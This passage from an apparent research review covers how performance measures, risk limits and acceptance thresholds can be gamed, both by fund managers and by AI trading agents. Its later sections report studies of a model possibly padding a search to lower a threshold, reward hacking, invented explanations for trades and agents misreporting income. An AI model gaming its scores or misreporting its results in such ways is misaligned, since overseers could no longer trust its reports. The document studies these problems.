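| Standard deviation of the ratios | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| K | 2.07 | 2.35 |
| Threshold | 1.04 | 0.82 |

A strategy with a ratio of 0.9 fails before the padding but would pass after it, although nobody has learned anything new about the strategy. According to Gençay, once a search has run a few dozen trials, adding any strategy within about one standard deviation of the average tends to lower the threshold. The easiest way to produce such strategies is to make slight variations on a mediocre one.

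### The variance floor and the threshold that cannot fall

Gençay tested two defences. The first, a variance floor, sets a minimum for V. The floor was 0.12 (a standard deviation of about 0.35), based on earlier searches. In the example above, V would reach the floor after 31 average strategies. From then on, only K would change, so every further trial would raise the threshold.

In the second defence, the threshold can rise but never fall, like a hedge fund's high-water mark, so padding the search can't undo an earlier increase. But one unusually good or bad trial can raise the threshold permanently. This gives a searcher who already has a promising strategy a mild incentive to propose harmless filler instead of exploring new ideas, because an unusual result could push the threshold above that strategy. However, filler uses up trials and cannot become a new winner.

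A third idea, calculating K from the number of effectively independent strategies, makes the problem worse, because adding near-duplicates would then lower both V and K. Gençay therefore kept the full count. This makes the threshold stricter than it needs to be, since near-duplicates are not independent trials. In these searches, 100 trials amounted to only six to eight independent streams of returns by one measure, and to between 10 and 32 by another.

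To measure the effect, Gençay replayed the recorded trials of 12 real searches and inserted 30 near-average variations after the thirtieth trial. The added variations lowered the unprotected threshold by a median of 0.18, close to the 0.21 in the example. The median fall was 0.05 with the variance floor, and the threshold that was not allowed to fall stayed the same. After the additions, at least one strategy passed the unprotected threshold in four of the 12 searches. With each defence, at least one strategy passed in one search.

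The early stopping rule also prevented the flood, because every search that used it ended before the thirtieth trial. In another version, each accepted strategy gave the search extra trials, so padding could in principle have replaced the trials it used, but the flood used more trials than the resulting acceptances added.

### What the gated searches reported

The main experiment consisted of 53 searches of up to 100 proposals each, with the design fixed in advance. In 37 searches, the system could certify only strategies that passed the threshold, and in 36 of these it certified none. In the other 16, it reported the best strategy it had found without applying the threshold, so all 16 produced a strategy.

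The later data gave no evidence that the gate had rejected an outstanding strategy. On US stocks, the median strategy from the ungated searches had a ratio of −0.22 with GPT-4.1 and 0.38 with Claude Sonnet 5. The one certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54. No strategy in the experiment, gated or ungated, had an interval that excluded zero.

The gate made the reports more cautious but did not improve the strategies. This helps investors, who would otherwise have received 16 recommendations without good evidence. But the confidence intervals were typically about ±0.9, too wide to rule out moderately good strategies. In three exploratory searches that also used company accounts, no strategy passed the gate, while comparable searches without the gate found strategies with ratios of up to 0.77 in later data.

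### Weak evidence of spontaneous gaming

The scripted flood shows that padding works, but not that a language model would pad unprompted. To test whether one would, Gençay varied what GPT-4.1 was told during the search and counted near-duplicates, strategies whose returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with an earlier strategy's.

| Information given to the model | Type of threshold | Median share of near-duplicates |
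|---|---|---|
| Its raw results | Can fall | 0.65 |
| Its raw results and the threshold | Can fall | 0.69 |
| Its raw results and the threshold | Cannot fall | 0.64 |

We would expect this pattern if the model were padding the search. The share rose when the model had information about a threshold it could lower, and returned to normal when the threshold could not fall. Gençay had also predicted that the effect would depend on the type of threshold.

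But the difference is only four near-duplicates per 100 trials, and each row comes from just three searches. When Gençay required a correlation of 0.90 or 0.99 instead of 0.95, the increase shrank to 0.00 or 0.01. Ungated searches with the same model, which had no threshold to lower, had median shares of 0.62 on US stocks and 0.66 on exchange-traded funds. Ordinary variation between searches could therefore explain most or all of the rise.

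Near-duplicates are also an imperfect sign of padding. A model that keeps refining its best strategy will produce many of them, but their ratios will be far above average and will tend to raise the threshold. A better test would count the added strategies with near-average ratios. The evidence that GPT-4.1 gamed the threshold spontaneously is therefore weak. The comparison also used only this one older model, so we can infer little from it about what a more capable model would do.

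### The cost of rejecting good strategies

A high rejection rate doesn't show that a gate works, because a gate that rejected every strategy would never certify a false one. Gençay's experiment contained no strategy known to be good, so it could not measure how many good ones the gate would reject. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured this by planting five real signals among 40 simulated strategies and repeating the simulation 400 times for each signal strength.

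Zheng's gate required a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95 and three other signs of reliability, such as a positive average return after removing the five best days. The table measures the signal's strength by its typical t-statistic in the data used for selection.

| Strength of the real signals | Without a gate: share of chosen strategies that were false | With a gate: share of simulations in which it accepted a strategy | With a gate: share of accepted strategies that were false |
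|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.4 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.9 | 1% | 60% | 0% |

The 40% in the first row comes from only about seven accepted strategies, so it is very uncertain. The second row is the best case for the gate, which eliminated false discoveries there. A control that accepted the top strategy equally often, but at random, was wrong 20% of the time. However, the gate accepted nothing in 95% of the simulations, even though real signals were always present. When the signals were strong, choosing the top strategy was almost always right, so the gate mainly caused missed opportunities.

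Zheng also found that when the tests used each strategy's total return, the gate rejected everything, including real signals with a t-statistic of 4. The strategies all moved with the market, and the market's volatility obscured the smaller gains from the signals. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the gate accepted a real signal of that strength in 98% of simulations. If a search certifies nothing, the gate may therefore be badly designed even if the strategies are good, and planting a known signal is a good way to check.

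### An audit of 91 papers

Most published research on trading with language models lacks basic safeguards. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers, 75 of which included a trading test.

| Feature of the trading test | Papers | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Deducted no trading costs | 38 | 51% |
| Modelled trading costs from data | 7 | 9% |
| Reported a number of trials, without adjusting for it | 23 | 31% |
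| Adjusted the results for the number of trials | 7 | 9% |
| Combined costs, a control for leakage and a trial count | 5 | 7% |

More papers reported how many trials they ran than Zhang had predicted, but 13 of the 23 counts were of repeated runs of the same strategy. Repeated runs show how much a strategy's results vary, not how many alternatives the researchers rejected. Only 17 papers either disclosed the size of their search or adjusted for it.

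Leakage from training was the most neglected problem. In 51 papers, the test period may have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of these did not control for it. Live trading is the most reliable control, because the model cannot have been trained on prices that do not exist yet, but only six papers used it.

Zhang used language models to classify the papers, but a program checked that every supporting quotation appeared in the text, and a second round on 18 papers agreed with the first in about 90% of cases or more. The 91 papers came from one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang sells research tools in this area but has released the data for others to check. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026), an earlier audit of 30 studies, also found that researchers usually describe the design of their trading systems more clearly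 than the assumptions behind their results.

Only 13 papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, too few to test Zhang's expectation that papers with shorter tests or no trading costs would report higher ratios. The median of those ratios was 2.0. The best of 25 worthless strategies also has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over twelve months, the median test period across the wider set of papers.

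## Performance measures designed to resist gaming

The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of trials, but a manager who sells crash insurance can pass it with a single trial. Ingersoll and Welch designed the manipulation-proof performance measure (MPPM) so that a manager without special information could not expect to raise it with any trading strategy. It is based on average utility, where utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the investor.

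### From the requirements to a formula

Rácz lists four requirements for a measure that resists gaming. It must give each fund a single number, so investors can rank funds. The number must depend on percentage returns, not on the fund's size. A manager with no information must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, while an informed manager must be able to. Finally, the measure must be consistent with how a market in equilibrium prices risk.

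An average of some function of each period's return can meet these requirements if the function is increasing and concave. Because it is increasing, a sure profit always raises the score. Because it is concave, each extra percentage point of return adds less than the one before, so a fair bet lowers the average and a manager gains nothing by taking risks that the market does not reward. Averaging also makes each month's contribution independent of the returns in other months, which removes the incentive to raise leverage after a bad start.

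The equilibrium requirement determines the exact curve. Let R be one plus the fund's return, B one plus the benchmark's return, and u the function. For each state of the market, let q be the price of insurance that pays out in that state and p the state's probability. A manager who can buy any payoff at market prices maximises the expected value of u by making its slope, u′(R), proportional to q/p. If the benchmark is lognormal and options have Black-Scholes prices, q/p is proportional to B^(−ρ), where ρ is a constant. So if we choose u′(R) = R^(−ρ), an uninformed manager maximises the expected value of u by holding the benchmark, and any option trade lowers it. The function with this slope is R^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), known as power utility.

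The MPPM converts the average utility into an annual rate of return:

MPPM = ln(average of [(1 + return)/(1 + riskless return)]^(1 − ρ)) / ((1 − ρ) × Δt)

Here Δt is the length of each period in years, which is 1/12 for monthly returns. A fund with an MPPM of 5% is worth as much to the investor as a riskless asset that pays 5 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills.

The constant ρ represents the investor's risk aversion. To match it to a benchmark, we divide the difference between ln(1 + expected benchmark return) and ln(1 + riskless return) by the variance of the benchmark's log return. If the benchmark has an expected return of 9% and a volatility of 15%, and the riskless asset pays 3%, ρ is 0.0566/0.0225, or about 2.5. Ingersoll and Welch used values between 2 and 4, which according to Rácz suit funds with leverage between 1.75 and 0.75. Morningstar compares funds with a very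 similar formula and sets ρ at 3, according to Maillard (2017), *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*.

### Five years with one crash

Suppose a fund earns an excess return of 1% in each of 60 months. With ρ = 3, every month contributes 1.01^(−2), and the MPPM is 12 × ln 1.01, or 11.9% a year. If the fund instead loses 40% in one of those months, that month contributes 0.6^(−2), or 2.78, while each of the others contributes 0.98. The average is 1.0103, its logarithm is 0.0102, and dividing by −2/12 gives an MPPM of −6.1% a year.

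The table compares these scores with the Sharpe ratio and two ratios that count only losses as risk. The Sortino ratio divides the mean excess return by the downside deviation, which is the square root of the average squared shortfall. The Omega ratio divides total gains by total losses. Both use a target of zero here.

| | 60 months at +1% | 59 months at +1%, one at −40% |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Sharpe ratio | Infinite | 0.21 |
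| Annual Sortino ratio | Infinite | 0.21 |
| Omega ratio | Infinite | 1.48 |
| MPPM, ρ = 2 | 11.9% | −1.6% |
| MPPM, ρ = 3 | 11.9% | −6.1% |
| MPPM, ρ = 4 | 11.9% | −12.4% |

Even with the crash, the fund finishes the five years about 8% ahead of Treasury bills, so its Sharpe ratio is positive. The negative MPPM means an investor with a ρ of 3 would have preferred the bills. About 10 points of the 18-point fall in the score come from the lower growth, 5 from the higher variance and 2 from the extra penalty for a loss so far from the average.

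That extra penalty is often small. Maillard measured it by generating 50,000 returns with a chosen volatility, skewness and kurtosis. When returns follow a bell curve, risk lowers the MPPM by ρ/2 times the variance, or about 6.5 percentage points a year for a fund with a monthly volatility of 6% and a ρ of 3. Each unit of negative skewness increases this reduction by about 3%, and each unit of kurtosis by less than 0.1%, so a skewness of −2 lowers the fund's MPPM by only about another 0.4 points a year. The penalties rise steeply with volatility and with ρ. In the example with the crash, the penalty is larger because the skewness is −7.6.

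### What the MPPM misses

All these measures use only past returns, so they cannot penalise a crash that has not happened yet, as the infinite ratios and the 11.9% in the middle column of the table show. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, an unskilled manager who risks the whole fund on binary puts to earn 4% a year has an 82% chance of reporting an MPPM of 3.9% after five years. The expected score is minus infinity, because the power utility of total ruin is minus infinity, but investors see only the actual score. This is why the paper can acknowledge that some performance measures are invulnerable to manipulation while proving that no fee scheme is.

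The MPPM also depends on the reported prices, so it would have counted Infinity Q's false gains. Smoothing raises the MPPM a little, because a concave function penalises volatility, though Rácz writes that smoothing cannot improve it. In the earlier smoothing example, where the fund's reported Sharpe ratio was 62% too high, the MPPM (with ρ = 3) rises from about 9.1% to 10.9%.

Someone also has to choose ρ, and the choice can change the ranking of funds. The studies Rácz reviews estimate investors' risk aversion at anywhere from 0.2 to 10. A fund company that could pick ρ after seeing the returns could use that choice to improve its score.

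Finally, the proof assumes that option prices match ρ. In the three-state example used earlier to derive the highest Sharpe ratio, crash insurance costs twice its average payout. With ρ = 3, the MPPM is 8.9% for the index and 9.3% for the payoff that maximises the Sharpe ratio. An uninformed manager can therefore raise the MPPM by selling insurance if the price is high enough. This has probably happened in practice, since Driessen and Maenhout found that investors with standard risk aversion gained from selling index puts. Such an investor is better off, but the higher score is not evidence of the manager's skill.

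### The doubt ratio

In 2010, the finance researcher Stephen Brown and colleagues used the MPPM to look for suspicious funds. They began with an approximation based on the mean m and variance v of a fund's log excess returns:

MPPM ≈ (m − (ρ − 1) × v/2)/Δt

Setting this to zero and solving for ρ gives the doubt ratio, 2m/v + 1. It is the risk aversion at which an investor is indifferent between the fund and Treasury bills. A stock index with a mean of 0.5% a month and a volatility of 4.5% has a doubt ratio of about 6. A fund with a mean of 1% and a volatility of 1% has a doubt ratio of about 200. Hardly anyone is cautious enough to refuse such a fund if its returns are real, so a ratio this high suggests that the returns are false or that the fund has hidden risks.

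According to Rácz, Brown's group found ratios significantly above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds. Funds of funds accounted for 11 of them, and event-driven funds for another seven. None of the 125 managed futures funds, which hold heavily traded contracts, had such a high ratio. Other statistical tests for manipulation had flagged 27 of the 34. This agreement is encouraging, but the tests all used the same reported returns, so it does not confirm that anyone cheated.

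Leverage is a bigger problem for the doubt ratio. Doubling a fund's leverage doubles its mean excess return but quadruples the variance, which roughly halves the ratio. Capital Decimation Partners, Lo's imaginary seller of S&P 500 puts, had a doubt ratio of only about 19, compared with about 16 for the index, because it took large positions. An honest fund of short-term bonds with a mean excess return of 0.05% a month and a volatility of 0.1% has a ratio of about 1,000. A high doubt ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a fund, but a fund with a low one may still be gaming its performance measures.

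Rácz compared the approximation with the exact MPPM, using seven years of daily returns for 32 Hungarian funds. The two formulas gave a fund the same rank in 94 of 96 comparisons, and the two versions of the doubt ratio agreed for 29 of the 32 funds. He recommends the exact formula because it is no harder to calculate and the approximation penalises risk less. The difference matters most when a fund has had a crash. In the 60-month example, the approximation gives −3.8% instead of −6.1%, because it leaves out skewness and kurtosis.

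### Sortino and Omega

Selling tail risk can also inflate performance measures that ignore gains when measuring risk. In the 60-month example, the Sortino and Omega ratios, like the Sharpe ratio, are infinite until the first crash.

The Sortino ratio is harder to game than the Omega ratio with the payoff that maximises the Sharpe ratio, but only when the record includes crashes at their true frequency. At that frequency, replacing the index with this payoff in the three-state example raises the Omega ratio from 1.67 to 2.21 but lowers the monthly Sortino ratio from 0.42 to 0.36, because squaring the losses gives the crash more weight.

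### Limits on value at risk

A bank or fund can limit the losses its traders risk in the future instead of scoring their past returns. Many use value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed only with a small probability, such as 1%. The size of the losses beyond that point does not affect the measure. A trader can therefore sell insurance against an event with a probability of 0.9% without raising a 1% value at risk.

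Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* finds that a value-at-risk limit can cause larger losses even if the manager is not trying to evade it. In the model, a manager maximises the utility of wealth at the end of the period, subject to a limit on the probability that wealth ends below a floor. The cheapest way to comply is to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst ones uninsured, because those cost the most to insure.

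In one of their examples, the manager invests for a year, the market has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and the limit allows a 1% chance of losing more than 10%. Without the limit, that chance would be 28%. With it, the manager ends with exactly 90 cents on the dollar in most of the outcomes that would otherwise have been worse. In exchange, the manager has at most 40 cents on the dollar in the worst 1% of outcomes, compared with 45 without the limit.

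The limit makes large losses much rarer, so some investors would accept the trade-off. Whether it also makes the worst losses larger depends on the model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added the risk of sudden price jumps and found that the manager then bought fuller protection, which reduced the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that managers with such limits tend to reduce the volatility of the whole market but in some cases make extreme losses more likely.

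Basak and Shapiro suggest limiting the expected size of losses below the floor instead of their probability, with the losses weighted by the price of insurance against them. A manager under this limit also buys some protection against the worst outcomes and loses less in them than a manager with no limit.

### CVaR limits and limited liability

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in outcomes at or beyond a chosen percentile, so it reflects the size of rare disasters. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, endorsed it in 2012 and 2013, and researchers have trained AI hedging agents to minimise it. But *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) proved that in many standard market models a CVaR limit does not restrain a trader with limited liability at all.

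Such a trader earns a bonus on gains but can lose no more than a job and a reputation, however large the loss. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.01%, and insurance that pays $100 million if it happens sells for $1.2 million. A trader who sells this insurance loses $98.8 million in the disaster and gains $1.2 million otherwise. The worst 1% of outcomes consists of the disaster and another 0.99% in which the trader keeps the premium. The average result across that 1% is a gain:

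(0.01 × −98.8 + 0.99 × 1.2)/1 = +$0.2 million

The CVaR is therefore negative, as if the trade had no risk. If the trader sells a thousand times as much insurance, the calculation shows a gain of $200 million in the worst 1% of outcomes, and the trade still meets any CVaR limit. The disaster would now cost $98.8 billion, but the trader would not have to pay it.

This works whenever insurance against some event costs more than 100 times the event's probability. For a CVaR that covers the worst 2.5% of outcomes, the threshold is 40 times. In the Black-Scholes model, q/p rises without limit as the market falls, so a suitable event always exists. But if the market's annual Sharpe ratio is 0.4, the event needed to defeat a 1% limit over one year has a probability below 10^(−30). Nobody trades insurance against anything so unlikely, so the proof alone is weak evidence about what real traders can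 do.

Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, collected the bid and ask prices of exchange-traded S&P 500 options on five days in February 2014. The options all expired on the same date in March. For each day, they searched for a portfolio that cost nothing, had a CVaR of zero or less and could make a profit. They estimated the probabilities in two ways, from past index returns and from the option prices. They found such a portfolio every day with both methods, even when the CVaR covered only the worst 0.4% of outcomes.

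The result depends heavily on the estimated probabilities, and nobody can measure the chance of a one-in-10,000 event well. It also assumes that the trader can deal in unlimited quantities at the quoted prices. Margin calls and a shortage of buyers, rather than the CVaR limit, would stop a real trader long before the position reached billions of dollars.

Armstrong and Brigo trace the weakness to the fact that doubling a portfolio doubles its CVaR, so a portfolio with a CVaR of zero or less passes a CVaR limit at any size. They propose limiting a measure that grows faster than the losses do, such as the average squared loss, which rises a hundredfold when the position grows tenfold. They prove that limits of this kind restrain the trader in any market with a finite number of assets and no opportunity for a riskless profit. The MPPM's concave function also penalises a large loss more than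 in proportion to its size.

*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) shows that a CVaR limit helps with some traders if it applies continuously and not just to the final result. If a trader can hold only shares, the limit becomes a cap on position size. For example, a one-day limit of $1 million on the worst 1% of outcomes allows about $30 million of a stock with a volatility of 20% a year. The cap would disappear only if the stock had an annual Sharpe ratio above about 42. But if the trader can also use options, the limit fails again, because the trader can keep replacing one very risky option with another that passes the test.

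### Checks that need more than returns

No formula based on returns alone can correct false prices, reveal a crash that has not happened or count a researcher's unreported trials. Those problems require other information, such as prices from an outside firm that uses independent inputs, a list of the fund's positions or a complete log of trials.

Disclosed positions can also expose false valuations. *Caught in the Act* (Cici, Kempf and Puetz, 2010) compared the share values hedge fund advisers reported with public closing prices. It found more misreporting among advisers who reported more often to their customers, so frequent reports from the manager are no substitute for independent prices.

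The table shows which problems each measure or check can detect or correct.

| Measure or check | Hidden tail risk | Smoothing | False marks | Changing leverage | Best of many trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPM | Only after a crash | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| Doubt ratio | Sometimes, if leverage is low | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Smoothing-adjusted Sharpe ratio | No | Yes | No | No | No |
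| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Partly, after a crash | No | No | No | Yes, with an honest count |
| Value at risk limit | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| CVaR limit | Partly, but options can defeat it | No | No | Partly | No |
| Outside pricing | No | Yes, if the prices are current | Yes, if the inputs are independent | No | No |
| Disclosure of positions | Yes, with independent stress tests | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
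| Complete log of trials | No | No | No | No | Yes |

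## Experiments with AI agents given a risk measure or trading score

Studies of human managers can rarely separate gaming from illiquidity, luck or an honest view of the market. With an AI agent, a researcher can change only the score and see how the trades change. In the clearest such experiment, a badly chosen risk measure led a hedging program to speculate. However, researchers appear not to have published any test of an agent told to maximise a Sharpe ratio and allowed to sell options, value its own positions or vary its leverage.

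### Turning a score into a training signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Profit can serve as the reward for each trade. The Sharpe ratio is harder to use because it is calculated from a whole trading record and does not show which trades raised or lowered it.

In the late 1990s, John Moody, Matthew Saffell and colleagues addressed this with the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes the ratio. Let A be a running average of past excess returns and B a running average of their squares, so the Sharpe ratio is A/√(B − A²). If the new return R gets a small weight η in both averages, A changes by η(R − A) and B by η(R² − B). The derivative of the Sharpe ratio with respect to η is the reward:

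reward = [B(R − A) − A(R² − B)/2]/(B − A²)^1.5

Suppose past returns have averaged 1% a month with a standard deviation of 3%. B is then 0.001, and the rewards are as follows.

| This month's return | Reward |
|---|---|
| −10% | −5.7 |
| 0% | −0.2 |
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.7 |
| 20% | −0.2 |

The reward peaks at a return of B/A, here 10%, and a gain of 20% earns no more than a gain of zero. The agent therefore has the same reason as a human manager to give up its largest gains. The peak moves up after poor results, which encourages larger bets. If the average return had been 0.2%, the peak would be at 45%. An agent that can observe its own record and maximises the expected reward for the next period follows exactly the leverage rule that Goetzmann and colleagues derived for fund managers.

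*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that later trading systems, such as FinRL and DeepTrader, also optimise risk-adjusted scores. Another approach, deep hedging, simulates thousands of market histories, calculates one score for all the results, and adjusts a neural network's parameters to improve that score, so it does not need a separate reward for each trade. By contrast, most language-model trading agents have no special training in trading. They follow written instructions, and researchers may use a Sharpe ratio only to evaluate them afterwards.

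### A hedger that stopped hedging

In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to protect someone who had sold a call option. The share price and the strike were both $100, the option had 63 trading days left, and the seller had received $3.16 for it. Each day, the network decided how many shares to hold, and it could borrow up to $100 to buy them.

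In delta hedging, the standard method, the hedger holds enough shares to offset the effect of a small price change on the option. This is roughly half a share when the price is near the strike, almost a whole share when the call is nearly certain to pay out, and almost none when it is nearly worthless.

The researchers trained each network on 400,000 simulated price histories and tested it on another 100,000. Every network had to minimise the CVaR of the final loss, but the level varied. At the 95% level, CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. At 50%, it is the average over the worst half, and at 1%, over all but the best 1%.

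| CVaR level | CVaR with delta hedging | CVaR with the network | Network's extra average profit | Rank correlation with delta hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$0.55 | −$1.92 | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| 20% | −$0.32 | −$1.58 | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| 50% | $0.18 | −$0.61 | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| 85% | $1.63 | $1.51 | −$0.04 | 0.94 |
| 90% | $2.18 | $2.06 | −$0.23 | 0.96 |
| 95% | $3.22 | $3.10 | −$0.37 | 0.97 |

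A negative CVaR is an average gain. At CVaR levels of 85% and above, the networks held more shares at about the same times as delta hedging did, and performed slightly better. At 50% and below, their positions were almost unrelated to hedging. They earned an extra $1.37 on average, 43% of the option's price, but with a fat left tail of large losses.

The nearly identical profits at the lower levels suggest that these networks all learned the same strategy. Shares in the simulation rose by an average of about 0.06% a day, or 15% a year, so the most profitable policy was probably to hold as many shares as the borrowing limit allowed, about 1.03 at the start. If so, the networks had learned to hold a covered call, which carries the same risk as selling a put.

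François and colleagues define a statistical arbitrage as a strategy that costs nothing and has a negative CVaR, which means it scores as safer than doing nothing. The difference between the network's trades and delta hedging met this definition at levels of 20% and below. At 50%, its CVaR was +$0.07, just outside the definition, so a formal test for speculation would have missed this case even though the network behaved the same way.

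Each network achieved a better score than delta hedging, so the fault lay in the score, which gave too much weight to ordinary gains, and not in the networks. The experiment does not show exactly where the behaviour changes, because the researchers tested no level between 50% and 85%. The threshold probably also depends on the market, since an average return of 15% a year makes speculation unusually attractive.

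### A follow-up with options

A network that can trade options has more ways to exploit a risk measure. In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025), networks used shares and a longer-dated call to hedge a straddle worth $7.55 on average. The simulated market reproduced the behaviour of S&P 500 returns and option prices from 1996 to 2020.

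With a CVaR level of 95% and no trading costs, the network reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes to $0.51, compared with $1.93 for the benchmark, delta-gamma hedging, which also allows for changes in the option's sensitivity to the share price. The difference between the two strategies had a CVaR of $1.72, so it was not a statistical arbitrage. The size of the network's option position was also almost uncorrelated with the option's expected profit.

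These results are good evidence that the networks were mainly hedging, but they do not show that a CVaR level of 95% is enough to prevent speculation. The researchers had added a penalty to the training score for strategies whose losses at any time exceeded the hedging portfolio's initial value. They added it because networks can learn to keep increasing their positions to recover earlier losses, much like a manager following the leverage rule. The 2024 network trained at 95% hedged without this penalty, but it could trade only shares.

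These networks also had only one option to trade, a call with its strike set at the initial share price, whereas Armstrong and Brigo's method of defeating a CVaR limit requires selling insurance against very unlikely events. Giving an agent a full range of strikes would be a harder test.

### Rewarding correct predictions

A score that seems to measure trading skill can reward the wrong behaviour. *The Losing Winner* (2025) describes a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, that researchers trained to predict whether bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. Its predictions became significantly more accurate, but it earned less in simulated trading than it had before this training.

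A reward for accuracy gives every correct prediction the same value. Suppose bitcoin moves by 1% on eight days and by 5% on two. A trader who is right on the eight quiet days and wrong on the other two has an accuracy of 80% but loses about 2%. A trader who makes the opposite predictions has an accuracy of 20% and gains about 2%. The paper calls its result reward hacking, but the model became better at the task it was rewarded for, which was a poor substitute for making money, without manipulating anything.

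### Rewarding noisy profits

Using profit as the reward creates a different problem, because a lucky trade earns as much as a skilful one. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, another small language model, to choose Chinese stocks from daily news summaries and explain its choices. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return on a Chinese stock index. They trained the model on data up to June 2025 and tested it from July to October in China and the United States.

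They also trained two versions with a second source of reward. Another language model judged whether the evidence, the explanation and the choice of stocks agreed, and gave a score s between 0 and 1. One version added 2s to the profit reward. The other multiplied gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s, so a well-supported trade received a larger reward if it made money and a smaller penalty if it lost money.

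| | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Sharpe ratio, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock index | 17.9% | 3.31 | | 10.4% | 2.42 |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 2.18 |
| Trained on profit only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 22.5% | 12.6% | 1.71 |
| Profit plus reasoning score | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 1.47 |
| Profit multiplied by reasoning score | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.1% | 15.3% | 1.95 |

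Training on profit alone raised the model's returns in China but ruined its explanations and reduced its returns in the United States, where it had not trained. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised stocks that did well during training and invented reasons for choosing them. Rewarding the reasoning corrected the explanations, but all three trained versions earned less in the United States than the untrained model.

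The financial results are much less certain than the change in the explanations. For a four-month test, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.7, larger than any difference in the table. None of the trained models had a higher Sharpe ratio than the local index, so their higher returns in China came with volatility that was higher by an even larger proportion. The near-perfect explanations also call for some caution, because the training reward and the final measure used similar scores.

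A simpler reward, profit multiplied by the reasoning score s, produced behavior closer to gaming. Under this rule, a 4% loss lowers the reward by 4 points if the explanation is perfect but by only 2 points if it scores 0.5, so the model benefits from explaining its losing trades badly. The average reasoning score was 0.71 for profitable trades and 0.58 for losing ones. But the model had to write each explanation before it knew the result, so it could exploit the rule only if it could partly predict its losses. The gap may also have arisen because poorly supported trades lost money more often.

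### Agents trading for their users

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest record of language-model agents trading outside the laboratory. The researchers work for DX Research Group, which built the two systems they studied. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded small cryptocurrencies for 21 days with their users' own money. In the second, between 500 and 599 agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that make it easy to use leverage. Most of their accounts held simulated money but used live prices.

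Both groups performed badly. The median account in the first group kept only about 49% of its value, partly because every trade cost 2.3% in fees. In the second group, 41% of recent trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange.

Unlike volatility-targeting funds, the agents did not reduce their leverage when volatility was higher. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions from the second system into six groups by the volatility of the asset before the trade. Median leverage was 5.0 in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile. The share of positions that the system had to close because losses had used up the collateral rose from 0.7% in the least volatile group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

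Leverage depended mainly on the users, who chose a risk tolerance from one to five. Each extra level raised leverage by about 0.4. When users gave a leverage figure in their written instructions, the agents usually followed it closely. Nothing else Barton and colleagues measured, including recent profits and losses, had a comparable effect, so there is no sign that these agents discovered the strategy of borrowing more after a bad start. But they had no particular reason to, because none of the objectives described in the study was a Sharpe ratio.

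Making the agents state the risk of forced closure did not help either. When agents calculated how far the price could move before the system closed their position, the system later closed 5.8% of those positions, compared with 1.2% for agents that did not. The calculation probably did not cause the difference, since agents tended to make it when they were trading aggressively. In a separate simulation, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) gave some agents accurate risk reports and others false reports or none. Accurate reports improved returns for some models but not for others.

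The agents' reports of their own results were unreliable. Some agents in the second system recorded income from funding payments, which traders on real exchanges make to each other, but the simulated accounts never received any. This would matter if investors judged agents by their own reports, but the researchers calculated performance from the trades. There is no evidence that the agents invented the income to improve a score.

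### Alpha Arena

The best-known public contest, Alpha Arena, began on October 17, 2025. The company nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange, according to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025). *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that all the models received the same instructions and data. Differences in their trading therefore came from the models or from chance.

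It is less clear what nof1 told the agents about the Sharpe ratio. *nof1.ai Alpha Arena 提示词工程逆向分析*, by wquguru, reconstructs the instructions from public documents, trading patterns and online discussion, but a reconstruction is weak evidence of the original wording. Even with the exact text, six accounts would be too few to show how the instructions affected risk-taking. Barton and colleagues also note that such contests publish profits and losses without detailed records of how the surrounding system shaped the agents' decisions.

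### Agents trading options

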